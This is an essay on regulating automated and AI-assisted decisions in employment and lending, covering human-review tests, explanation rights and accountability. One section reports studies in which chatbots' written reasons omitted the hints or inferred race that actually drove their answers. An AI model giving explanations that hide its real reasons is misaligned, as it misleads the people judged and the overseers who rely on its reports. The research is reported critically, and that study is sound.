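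The manager with the chatbot has the authority and her notes, but a glance at five numbers is hard to call analysis. The regulations cover hiring, promotion, dismissal, pay (expressly including bonuses) and lending. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that wording.

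In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required California employers to notify job applicants as well as workers (Fisher Phillips). The state has since added a narrower law, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described it as the first law of its kind in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*). It doesn't regulate hiring decisions, and its rules on human review cover only discipline and dismissal.

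Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other material such as personnel files, examples of work or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The law doesn't define "primarily".

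A reviewer could satisfy this rule without discovering much. If software recommends a warning for poor attendance, the reviewer may check the attendance records that the software used. This would expose a calculation error, but not that a supervisor had approved the absences without recording the approval. Supervisors' evaluations also count as corroboration, and the law doesn't require supervisors to have reached them without AI. If a manager's chatbot gave an employee a 2 this year, that rating could help corroborate another system's recommendation to dismiss him next year.

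SB 947 is stronger on proof. In a case about these rules, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though courts can also grant other remedies.

### Laws that apply even when a person decides

Some lawmakers have avoided the argument over human involvement by writing rules that apply whenever software plays a part in the decision. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, borrowers can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a loan officer also considered the application. This intervention includes an explanation and a review of the decision.

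The EU's Platform Work Directive, which countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers automated systems that make *or support* decisions about people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee the systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Uber's drivers would therefore no longer have to show that a decision was solely automated for these rules to apply. They might still have to argue about whether the person named as the decision-maker really made the decision.

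Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers jobs and lending, among other areas. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. It therefore probably doesn't apply to a manager who decides her staff's ratings and has a chatbot tidy up the comments, but probably does apply to one who asks the chatbot for the ratings.

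Colorado's law may not cover an ordinary chatbot. It exempts some general conversational tools if nobody markets, configures or intends them for decisions the law covers and their terms of use prohibit that use. A manager who ignores those terms has arguably intended that use, but the wording is open to dispute. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law's main duties, has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules. The law requires those rules to clarify notices and people's rights, but not this exemption.

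If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then request a "meaningful human review" by a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output". That definition excludes rubber-stamping more clearly than most. But the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which a lender with thousands of refusals might read as permission to review few of them. The law replaces Colorado's more ambitious 2024 act and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

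Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed in May 2026, uses a similar test for employment. The act covers a score if it is a "substantial factor", one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" (LexBlog). Before the decision, employers will have to tell applicants and staff in writing which technology they use, why they use it and what personal data it uses, according to Ogletree Deakins. Most of the act took effect on 1 October 2026, but Holland & Knight (2026) reports that these duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027. On that reading, an employer that deploys its software before that date might not have to comply with them.

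New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, has a more mechanical test. It covers a score used for hiring or promotion if the score is the only factor, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. If an employer gives 40% of the weight to a score and 30% each to an interview and a work sample, the law covers the score. If the interview gets 40% and the score and work sample get 30% each, it may not. But if the score also decides who gets an interview, it is the only factor at that stage, and the final weights don't affect applicants it has already excluded.

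Employers covered by the New York law must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. They don't have to involve a human in the decision. Connecticut's act doesn't require such an audit (Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave*).

### The AI Act and the purpose of the system

The duties imposed by the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what an AI system is intended to do. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, and informing decisions about promotion or dismissal. It also includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The duties for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

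The provider must then design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias. The employer or lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties apply even if somebody else signs the decision. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence the outcome are exempt, unless they profile people, as systems that score applicants or employees normally do.

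The manager's chatbot doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because its developer probably never intended it to rate employees. But a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. Her employer could then be responsible for testing, documentation and risk management that it can't practically carry out. It isn't clear whether one manager's unauthorised use would make the company a provider. An employer that officially told all its managers to use a chatbot this way would be at much greater legal risk.

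### Three cases under the main tests

The table applies these laws to three people. A recruiter reads only the applications above a cut-off, and everyone below it receives an automatic rejection. A manager glances at a chatbot's ratings and enters them, and the ratings determine bonuses. A loan officer may override a credit score but does so in 1% of cases. The answers assume that each person works where the law applies. Most of the answers, except those for laws that cover only employment, are judgements about how a court or regulator would probably see the case.

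| Law and status in December 2026 | Recruiter with a cut-off | Manager with a chatbot | Loan officer with 1% overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | Solely automated for everyone below the cut-off | Arguably solely automated, if losing a bonus is significant enough | Covered if the score comes from an agency like SCHUFA; otherwise depends on the officer's review |
| UK Act of 2025 (in force) | No meaningful involvement below the cut-off; lawful with safeguards | Doubtful that a glance is meaningful | Depends on the review; the 1% is a warning sign |
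| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | High-risk | Performance evaluation is high-risk, but the chatbot's intended purpose is disputed | High-risk |
| California privacy rules (compliance due by January 2027) | Covered | Probably covered, because a glance isn't analysis | Covered if the officer doesn't analyse the case, though federal privacy law takes much lending data outside the rules |
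| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Review duties don't apply | Review duties don't apply unless the rating leads to discipline or dismissal | Doesn't apply |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Covered | Probably covered, subject to the chatbot exemption | Covered |
| Connecticut SB 5 (duties on employment decisions from October 2027) | Covered | Probably covered, if the employer has deployed the chatbot | These duties don't apply |
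| New York City Local Law 144 (in force) | Covered | Not covered unless the rating is used for promotion | Doesn't apply |

The recruiter's case is the easiest. She may read hundreds of applications with great care, but she reads only those above the cut-off, and the tests have to be applied to each applicant separately. Her employer could truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision, because she reviews everyone it hires, but no person decided to reject the applicants below the cut-off.

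The manager is the hardest to classify. She chose the evidence, knows the employees and could have changed any number, so she had more of what the tests require than Uber's reviewers seem to have had. If the employee complained, she might sincerely say that she had checked his rating against her own impression, and she might be right. But if she would have entered a 3 just as readily, she contributed little to the judgement beyond her notes. Her case is easier to resolve under the Colorado and Connecticut laws, where it's enough that the chatbot's number affected the rating.

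If the loan officer overrides 1% of scores and handles 1,000 applications, 400 of them below the cut-off, he makes ten overrides. Even if all ten help low scorers, he still refuses 97.5% of low scorers, so an outside agency's score would probably have the determining role that the CJEU described. If he overrides the score only to refuse people who passed, he refuses every low scorer. The British test, though, depends on how closely he read each file, which a low override rate can't show.

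### Token reviewers and what regulators can check

A company could respond to these tests by paying someone to confirm whatever the software recommends. A person who spends ten seconds on each of 10,000 applications needs about 28 hours. If that counted as human involvement, the company could avoid the rules on automated decisions for less than a week's wages. Rejected applicants would be worse off than if the company had openly automated the decision, because they would get the same result without the right to contest it under those rules.

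Companies have the most reason to present an automated decision as a human one under Article 22, where an automated decision can be unlawful. The temptation should be weaker in the UK, where an employer that admits a decision was automated only has to provide safeguards, though some will still prefer to avoid that work. In Colorado, a token reviewer doesn't help a company if the score still affects the outcome. But a rule this broad also covers companies whose staff really do decide, which may be one reason why its duties are mostly notices, records and reviews on request. Lawmakers seem to find it easier to impose strict duties when they cover fewer decisions.

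Defenders of the human-involvement tests can reply that regulators don't have to assume a human reviewer had real influence on a decision, and that the Amsterdam appeal court didn't assume it. Investigators can check whether the reviewer had authority to change the result, how long she spent on each case, what information she could see, and how often she disagreed with the AI's score.

Time is the most useful of these for exposing a fake review. Nobody can read a CV and a set of interview answers in ten seconds. Longer times are weaker evidence of a real review, because the reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Authority is easy to write into a job description, so an investigator would do better to look for people who have used it and find out how their managers reacted.

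Override records are useful only if someone knows roughly how often the system is wrong. Suppose an audit finds that a tool misreads 5% of the CVs it rejects, or about 50 in 1,000 rejections. A reviewer who checked those 1,000 and caught only one mistake in ten would make about five corrections on average, and the chance of her making none would be below 1%. A record with no corrections would therefore be strong evidence that she wasn't reviewing the cases. But if the tool misread only 0.2% of the CVs, the same reviewer would have about an 82% chance of making no corrections, so an empty record would be very weak evidence that she wasn't reviewing them.

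A rating of "promise" or cultural fit has no known error rate to compare with how often reviewers override it. A regulator could still set a minimum override rate, but that would give companies a reason to tell reviewers to change a few results each week, whether or not those results were wrong.

So the reply is fairly convincing for large employers and lenders whose systems log every case, but somebody still has to look. The ICO learned how recruiters treated candidates rated red because employers volunteered to talk to it, and Uber's drivers had to take their case to an appeal court. Rules about proof may matter more than the exact definition of human involvement. Uber lost on the three deactivations because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done, and SB 947 will put California employers in a similar position when they discipline or dismiss someone. Colorado will require companies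 to keep for three years the records they need to demonstrate compliance, but the examples it gives are system versions and change logs rather than the time a reviewer spent.

None of these checks works well for the manager. If she used a chatbot through her personal account, her employer has no log of the prompt, the answer or the few seconds she spent on it.

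## Reasons and appeal for the person judged

Suppose the employee who lost his bonus asks his manager why he got a 2. She can forward the chatbot's paragraph, which mentions a late project and the client's complaint. If he replies that the client withdrew the complaint in June, she may not know whether that should change his rating, because she never worked out how much the complaint counted. He has received some explanation, but it's hard to see how he could appeal against the rating.

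### The argument from justification

The moral case for giving him something better can be put in four steps:

1. An organisation must be able to justify a decision that shapes someone's livelihood to that person.
2. To justify it, the organisation needs reasons on which it actually based the decision.
3. An unexplained score supplies no such reasons.
4. So an unexplained score can't stand as the decision.

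The first step is plausible because the person judged can use reasons to correct a mistake, argue that something was unfair, or work differently next year. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on roughly these grounds in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), and calls the interest behind it "informed self-advocacy".

The second step rules out pretexts. Suppose a manager dismisses someone for complaining about safety but tells him it was for being late. He may have been late, and lateness may be a good ground for dismissal. But he can't contest the decision she actually made, and arriving on time wouldn't have saved his job.

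The third step of the argument covers only scores that nobody can explain. A lender with a points table can show a refused applicant where she lost points, so the argument doesn't count against AI or formulas in general. It does apply to a manager who gives an employee a 2 on instinct and can't say why.

### Whether people's own reasons are any better

One objection is that people often make up their reasons after deciding. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people assess applicants for jobs such as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated, and participants tended to decide that the job needed whichever strengths the male applicant had. If asked for their reasons, they would have said something sensible about street experience or education, but the applicant's gender had influenced which of these they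 thought mattered.

So a human decision can fail the second step too. This weakens any argument for replacing scores with unexplained human verdicts, but it doesn't show that real reasons are unnecessary. The male applicant's rival has a serious complaint because the stated reason wasn't the real one. Invented reasons can also be exposed over time. If a manager marks one employee down for a client's complaint and ignores a similar complaint about another, the first employee can point to the difference, and the manager has to answer him.

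Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. A scorecard similarly fixes the weights in advance, so on this objection a good scorecard may do better than both the manager and the chatbot.

### Whether accuracy matters more

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that loan applicants may care more about getting the right decision than about hearing reasons. Suppose two lenders each receive applications from 1,000 people who would all repay. The first gives reasons and wrongly refuses 100 of them, while the second gives no reasons and wrongly refuses 60. Someone choosing between the lenders before applying has a good case for picking the second.

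The second lender can also justify its decisions by defending its procedure. When an employer tosses a coin between two equally good candidates, it has no reason for preferring the winner, but the loser can accept that the method was fair. Similarly, the lender could tell a refused applicant that it uses the most accurate score available and that any other method would turn away more people like her. This is a real justification, so the second step of the argument is too strong as it stands.

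But reasons can make decisions more accurate. If 50 of the 100 people the first lender wrongly refused used its reasons to find an error and get the decision changed, only 50 wrongful refusals would remain, and the first lender would do better than the second. How often this happens depends on how many refusals come from mistakes an applicant could recognise, such as someone else's missed payment in her file.

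Lenders may be able to use models they can explain without giving up much accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as credit records do.

The objection also depends on evidence that the score is accurate, and the manager has none for the chatbot's ratings. She has no procedure to defend and no reasons of her own, so the argument applies almost fully to her rating of 2. A lender with a well-tested but opaque score is in a better position, as long as refused applicants have some other way of catching errors.

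### The complaint about being reduced to a number

People judged by an algorithm often have a different complaint, that it leaves out what can't be counted. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) tested this from the point of view of the people affected, whereas most research on distrust of algorithms is about the people who use them.

In their first study, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half of its workforce. They rated the process 4.92 out of 7 for fairness when managers chose the employees and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6, and gave about as much weight to things like hours worked. But they expected it to give less weight to leadership, attitude and potential, and this expectation accounted for part of the difference in fairness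 ratings.

A larger study used 1,654 employees of a private university who knew that changes to HR practice were coming. Each read about one possible process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The algorithm again seemed less fair than an HR team, but by only 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. Processes that emphasised figures such as hours worked seemed less fair than those that emphasised qualities such as leadership, by a larger 0.28 points, whether the HR team or the algorithm decided. Much of the complaint is therefore about being judged on figures, and an HR department that did this would presumably hear some of the same objections.

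Newman and colleagues also told 197 students exactly what a performance review would take into account, including a video in which employees could put their results in context. The students still rated the review less fair when an algorithm did it (3.87) than when a manager did (4.35). They also agreed more strongly that the algorithm would "just reduce me to a number" than that the manager would. Telling people which factors count therefore doesn't seem to be enough to reassure them, at least when they doubt that software can understand those factors.

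Adding a person at the end may not reassure them either. In another study, an algorithm set employees' bonuses and the HR team could adjust them by up to 10%. Participants saw this as closer to a decision by an algorithm than by people. They were more comfortable when the HR team decided first and could consult the algorithm.

These people were all reacting to a short description of a process, and none had a bonus or a job at stake in it. The studies also predate the spread of chatbots, which can read a paragraph about leadership and respond fluently. This might make the complaint rarer without making it less justified. Feeling that a process is unfair also doesn't show that it is. If formulas predict better than managers do, some of the people who feel reduced to a number were assessed more accurately than they would have been by a person.

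Still, reasons seem to be only part of what someone like the employee who got the 2 wants. He also wants someone to consider that the client withdrew the complaint, which the manager's notes don't mention.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American borrowers have had a right to know why a lender refused them credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. This *adverse action notice* must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

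According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This requirement matches the second step of the moral argument. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

A points table makes it possible to work the reasons out. Suppose a lender uses four items and refuses anyone with fewer than 600 points. An applicant gets 565. The lender can compare her points on each item with the average for people who only just passed:

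| Item | Highest possible | Average of those who just passed | Applicant | Points below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 220 | 205 | 205 | 0 |
| Share of card limit used | 180 | 155 | 135 | 20 |
| Years with the same bank | 160 | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 140 | 135 | 120 | 15 |
| Total | 700 | 605 | 565 | 40 |

She fell furthest short on her card balance and her recent applications for credit, so those are her two main reasons. The commentary describes this method and a similar one that uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results.

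A different comparison can change which reason comes first. If the lender measured her against the highest possible points, she would have lost 55 on her years with the bank, 45 on her card balance, 20 on recent applications and 15 on missed payments. Her short history with the bank would then be the first reason, though people who passed scored hardly any higher on it. She might think she could only wait, even though using less of her card limit could have raised her card balance points to 175 and her total to 605.

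Even when the notice is accurate, the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She learns that recent applications were a reason, but not why the lender thinks they predict default, or whether they do. The notice helps her correct her record and plan her next application, but is much less useful for challenging the scorecard.

More complicated models make the reasons harder to find. If the effect of a recent credit application on the score depends on the applicant's income, the age of her account and a hundred other facts, the application isn't worth a fixed number of points. Lenders can use statistical methods to divide the score among its inputs, but these methods also need something to compare the applicant with, and different methods sometimes give different results.

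In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they couldn't use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a second circular, it warned them not to tick the nearest reason on the official sample form when the real reason was different.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the withdrawal covered 67 documents and didn't question the content of any. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and its commentary says those reasons must be accurate. A lender that can't explain its model therefore has much the same legal problem as before, though the federal regulator seems less likely to raise it.

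American law gives refused borrowers a stronger right to an explanation than it gives most employees. A private employer usually doesn't have to give a reason for a low rating or even a dismissal. Colorado's law will be an exception, as it is due to require an explanation of an automated system's role in such decisions.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold* and scores as consumer reports

Two job applicants are using a lawsuit to seek some of the rights that borrowers have. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik applied for jobs in 2025 through software made by Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Neither got an interview (AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*). They sued Eightfold in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and two California laws. Kistler told the New York Times that the companies are "not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue" (LegalReader's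 *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes*, 2026).

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that gather information about people and supply it to others for decisions about loans, insurance or jobs. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report from one of these companies, known as a *consumer report*. If it intends to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can dispute anything inaccurate, and the company that supplied the report must investigate.

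Kistler and Bhaumik argue in their complaint that Eightfold's "Match Score", which ranks candidates, is a consumer report (ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026)). They allege that Eightfold compiled personal data without the necessary disclosures or consent, and that its system labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). They also allege that the company scraped data on more than a billion workers (Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*).

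In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it isn't a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). Workday makes a similar argument about who decides, but Eightfold's depends on where the information comes from. Eightfold looks like a supplier of office tools if its software only reads the CV an applicant submitted, but much more like a credit bureau if the software adds facts from elsewhere that she has never seen.

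A third withdrawn CFPB circular covered background dossiers and algorithmic scores in employment. Its withdrawal leaves the applicants with less official support, but the court must apply the statute regardless of the regulator's current policy.

Winning would give applicants a right to dispute inaccurate facts. Someone whose profile listed the wrong degree could have it corrected, ideally before the employer rejected her. But that right might not help if every fact was correct and the software still gave her a low score. She could see that her experience had earned a 2 out of 5 without learning why.

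Credit law already separates facts from reasons. In the sample notice that CustomsMobile reproduces, the lender tells the applicant that she can get a free copy of her credit report and dispute errors, but that the reporting agency "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the reasons. In the SCHUFA case, the European court took nearly the opposite view of an agency's role when its score largely determines the result.

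### The European right to an explanation

The leading European case on what such an agency must explain began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and that trade secrecy protected the rest.

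The information she did get made matters worse, because it included a score showing that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough. The company provided nothing further, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done its duty.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of solely automated decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The court's reasoning closely follows the moral argument that people have a right to contest these decisions and can't use it properly unless they first understand the reasons.

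She also has to be able to follow the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy the duty. The CJEU suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell the applicant with 565 points that she would have passed if she had used less of her card limit. That explanation is accurate and doesn't reveal the lender's whole table.

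A lender can also be selective when it tells a rejected applicant what change would have got her approved. Several changes might have been enough, and the lender could mention the one that sounds most reasonable. She still wouldn't know whether the lender was right to consider that factor at all.

The CJEU rejected the Austrian rule that generally excluded access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The regulator or court can therefore check the company's explanation even if CK never sees the formula.

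Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made using most kinds of high-risk system, including those for hiring, performance reviews and credit scoring. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the employer or lender to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision isn't solely automated, so an employee could use it even if his manager had really thought about his rating. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and it will probably have little effect before the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

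German regulators have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 (HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025)). The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing, and the company didn't answer adequately when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its process. In 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case (BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023)).

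These customers had good credit, so some of the refusals may have been mistakes, which suggests why reasons are worth having. But the Hamburg authority fined the company for its inadequate answers and didn't say whether anyone received a card as a result. A person can get an explanation without getting the decision corrected.

### Whether a chatbot's stated reasons are the real ones

All of these rules depend on the organisation being able to find out why the system produced its score. This is possible with a points table, but an organisation using a chatbot would naturally turn to the paragraph that comes with the rating, and research suggests that this paragraph is poor evidence of the reasons for the score.

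One reason is the order in which the chatbot writes its answer. If it writes the 2 before the paragraph, the paragraph can't have influenced the 2. The model has generated text to fit the number and the notes, much as it would have for a 3. Asking for the reasons first helps somewhat, because they can then influence the number, but something else in the notes can still influence both.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned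 the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of honesty.

In a second experiment, reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several language models decide which job candidates to interview. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models could infer a candidate's race from clues like a college affiliation, but their written reasoning gave no sign that race had affected their decisions. A rejected applicant who asked for an explanation might have received one that discussed his experience but not his race.

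Developers have replaced most of these models, and newer ones may disclose more. The hints were also artificial, and a manager's notes don't usually contain a hidden right answer. But an employer can't assume that a better-written explanation is more truthful. Chatbots have become very good at writing plausibly, which makes a false reason harder to notice.

The manager could learn more by changing the notes than by asking the chatbot to elaborate. Suppose she submits them 20 times with the client's complaint and 20 times without it. If the employee gets a 2 in 16 of the runs with the complaint and 15 of the runs without it, the complaint made little difference, even if the chatbot mentions it in every paragraph it writes. If the number of 2s drops from 16 to 3 when she removes the complaint, it was a main reason for the score. This test is close to the explanation the CJEU suggested, and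 it relies on the scores the model gives rather than on what it writes about itself.

The test can miss a cause, because two facts might each be enough for a 2, and then removing either one changes nothing. She would also have to think of the right facts to remove, and the tone of her notes may have mattered more than any fact in them. Even if the test showed that the complaint caused the 2, she would still have to decide whether a complaint that the client later withdrew should cost someone a bonus, which is the judgement she had left to the chatbot.

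### The Houston teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by a *value-added* score, which estimates a teacher's effect by comparing her students' improvement on tests with the improvement a model predicts. The district used the scores in appraisals and in decisions about whose contracts to end. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores and kept the method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the formula.

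The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and federal judge Stephen Smith ruled on the main legal issues in May 2017. The district admitted it didn't verify or audit the scores. The teachers could get some general information about the method, but their expert couldn't reproduce their scores from it. A mistyped test result or an error in the code could have made a score wrong, and the teacher would have had no way of finding out.

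Correcting a mistake would have been difficult even if someone had found one. Each score depended on other teachers' results, so the district would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which could have changed other teachers' scores. The district had therefore told teachers that it wouldn't normally recalculate a final score.

The judge held that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer can't take away a protected job without due process, which includes a real opportunity to contest the grounds. A hearing is of little use to a teacher who can't check the number the district relies on. The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

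He also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. The Constitution allows a government to use fairly imprecise methods, as long as they have some rational connection to its aims. So the teachers' strongest claim was that they couldn't check the scores, and it didn't require them to prove that the scores were inaccurate. The district settled before trial, in October 2017, and agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores couldn't be verified.

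The constitutional rule covers only public employers, so the employee with the 2 couldn't use it against a private company. His score is also harder to check than the teachers' scores were. SAS could have rerun its formula on the same data and shown whether it had made a mistake, whereas running the chatbot again might give him a 3 without showing that the 2 was wrong.

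## How to keep a human accountable for the decision

If the employee who was rated 2 appeals his rating, he needs to reach somebody who can change it. An *accountable decision-maker* is a named person who can change a decision, understands its grounds and must answer for it. This person needs enough time to assess the case, or she can't understand the grounds. The manager's name is on the employee's rating, but that alone doesn't make her accountable in this sense.

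### The four conditions

*Authority to change the outcome* has to exist in practice. Suppose a loan officer may depart from a credit score, but only with a written justification and his supervisor's approval, while agreeing takes one click. He formally has the authority, but using it takes half an hour and perhaps an awkward conversation. The manager has more real authority because she can type a 3 instead of a 2 without asking anyone.

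*Knowledge of the grounds* means knowing the facts of the case and why they justify the result. The manager must be able to say why a late project and a complaint justify a 2, but she doesn't have to understand how a language model works. Information about the software is a poor substitute for this knowledge. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at catching its errors.

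*Time to assess the case* is easy to calculate. A recruiter who has one eight-hour day to review 400 rejections has 72 seconds for each. But a manager can also use her time badly without AI. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, objects in Carrier Management (2025) to a manager who lets AI grade his work and then reads him the result. He adds that he would probably feel just as bad if she spent her few hours reading 2% of his work and based the review on that.

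A manager *has to answer for the decision* if someone can ask for her reasons and she faces consequences when they are bad. HR could require her to defend the rating to the employee and to her own boss. This is fair only if she had the authority, knowledge and time to decide differently.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the person nearest to it suffers.

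One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that cooled the system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of a crucial water level. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

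Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the workers' mistakes contributed. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks after they learned of the clogging, and the plant's designers had created a control room that misled the people in it. The operators were easy to blame because they were the last to touch the controls.

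Something similar could happen in hiring. Suppose a company buys a screening tool, gives a recruiter one day to review 400 rejections, and records her as the decision-maker. If the tool turns out to have rejected qualified older applicants, the company can claim that she should have noticed. The manager with the chatbot fits the idea less well, because nobody made her use it and she could have rated five people herself. She deserves much of the blame for a careless rating of 2.

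In the German experiment, people who had delegated a failed task to an algorithm were treated more leniently. This is compatible with Elish's argument because those people had chosen to delegate. An executive who picked the tool may escape blame by pointing to it, while the recruiter who had to check its output takes the blame for missing the error.

### How oversight rules can protect bad systems

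Green studied 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

First, people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Green cites a study in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override algorithms that assess defendants, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing.

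The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system easier to defend. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that he would have got the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

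His account of a wrongful arrest in Detroit resembles Elish's account of Three Mile Island. Facial recognition software had produced a false match, and the companies behind it blamed the officers who used it. The police chief also blamed the officers and called their investigation sloppy, though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

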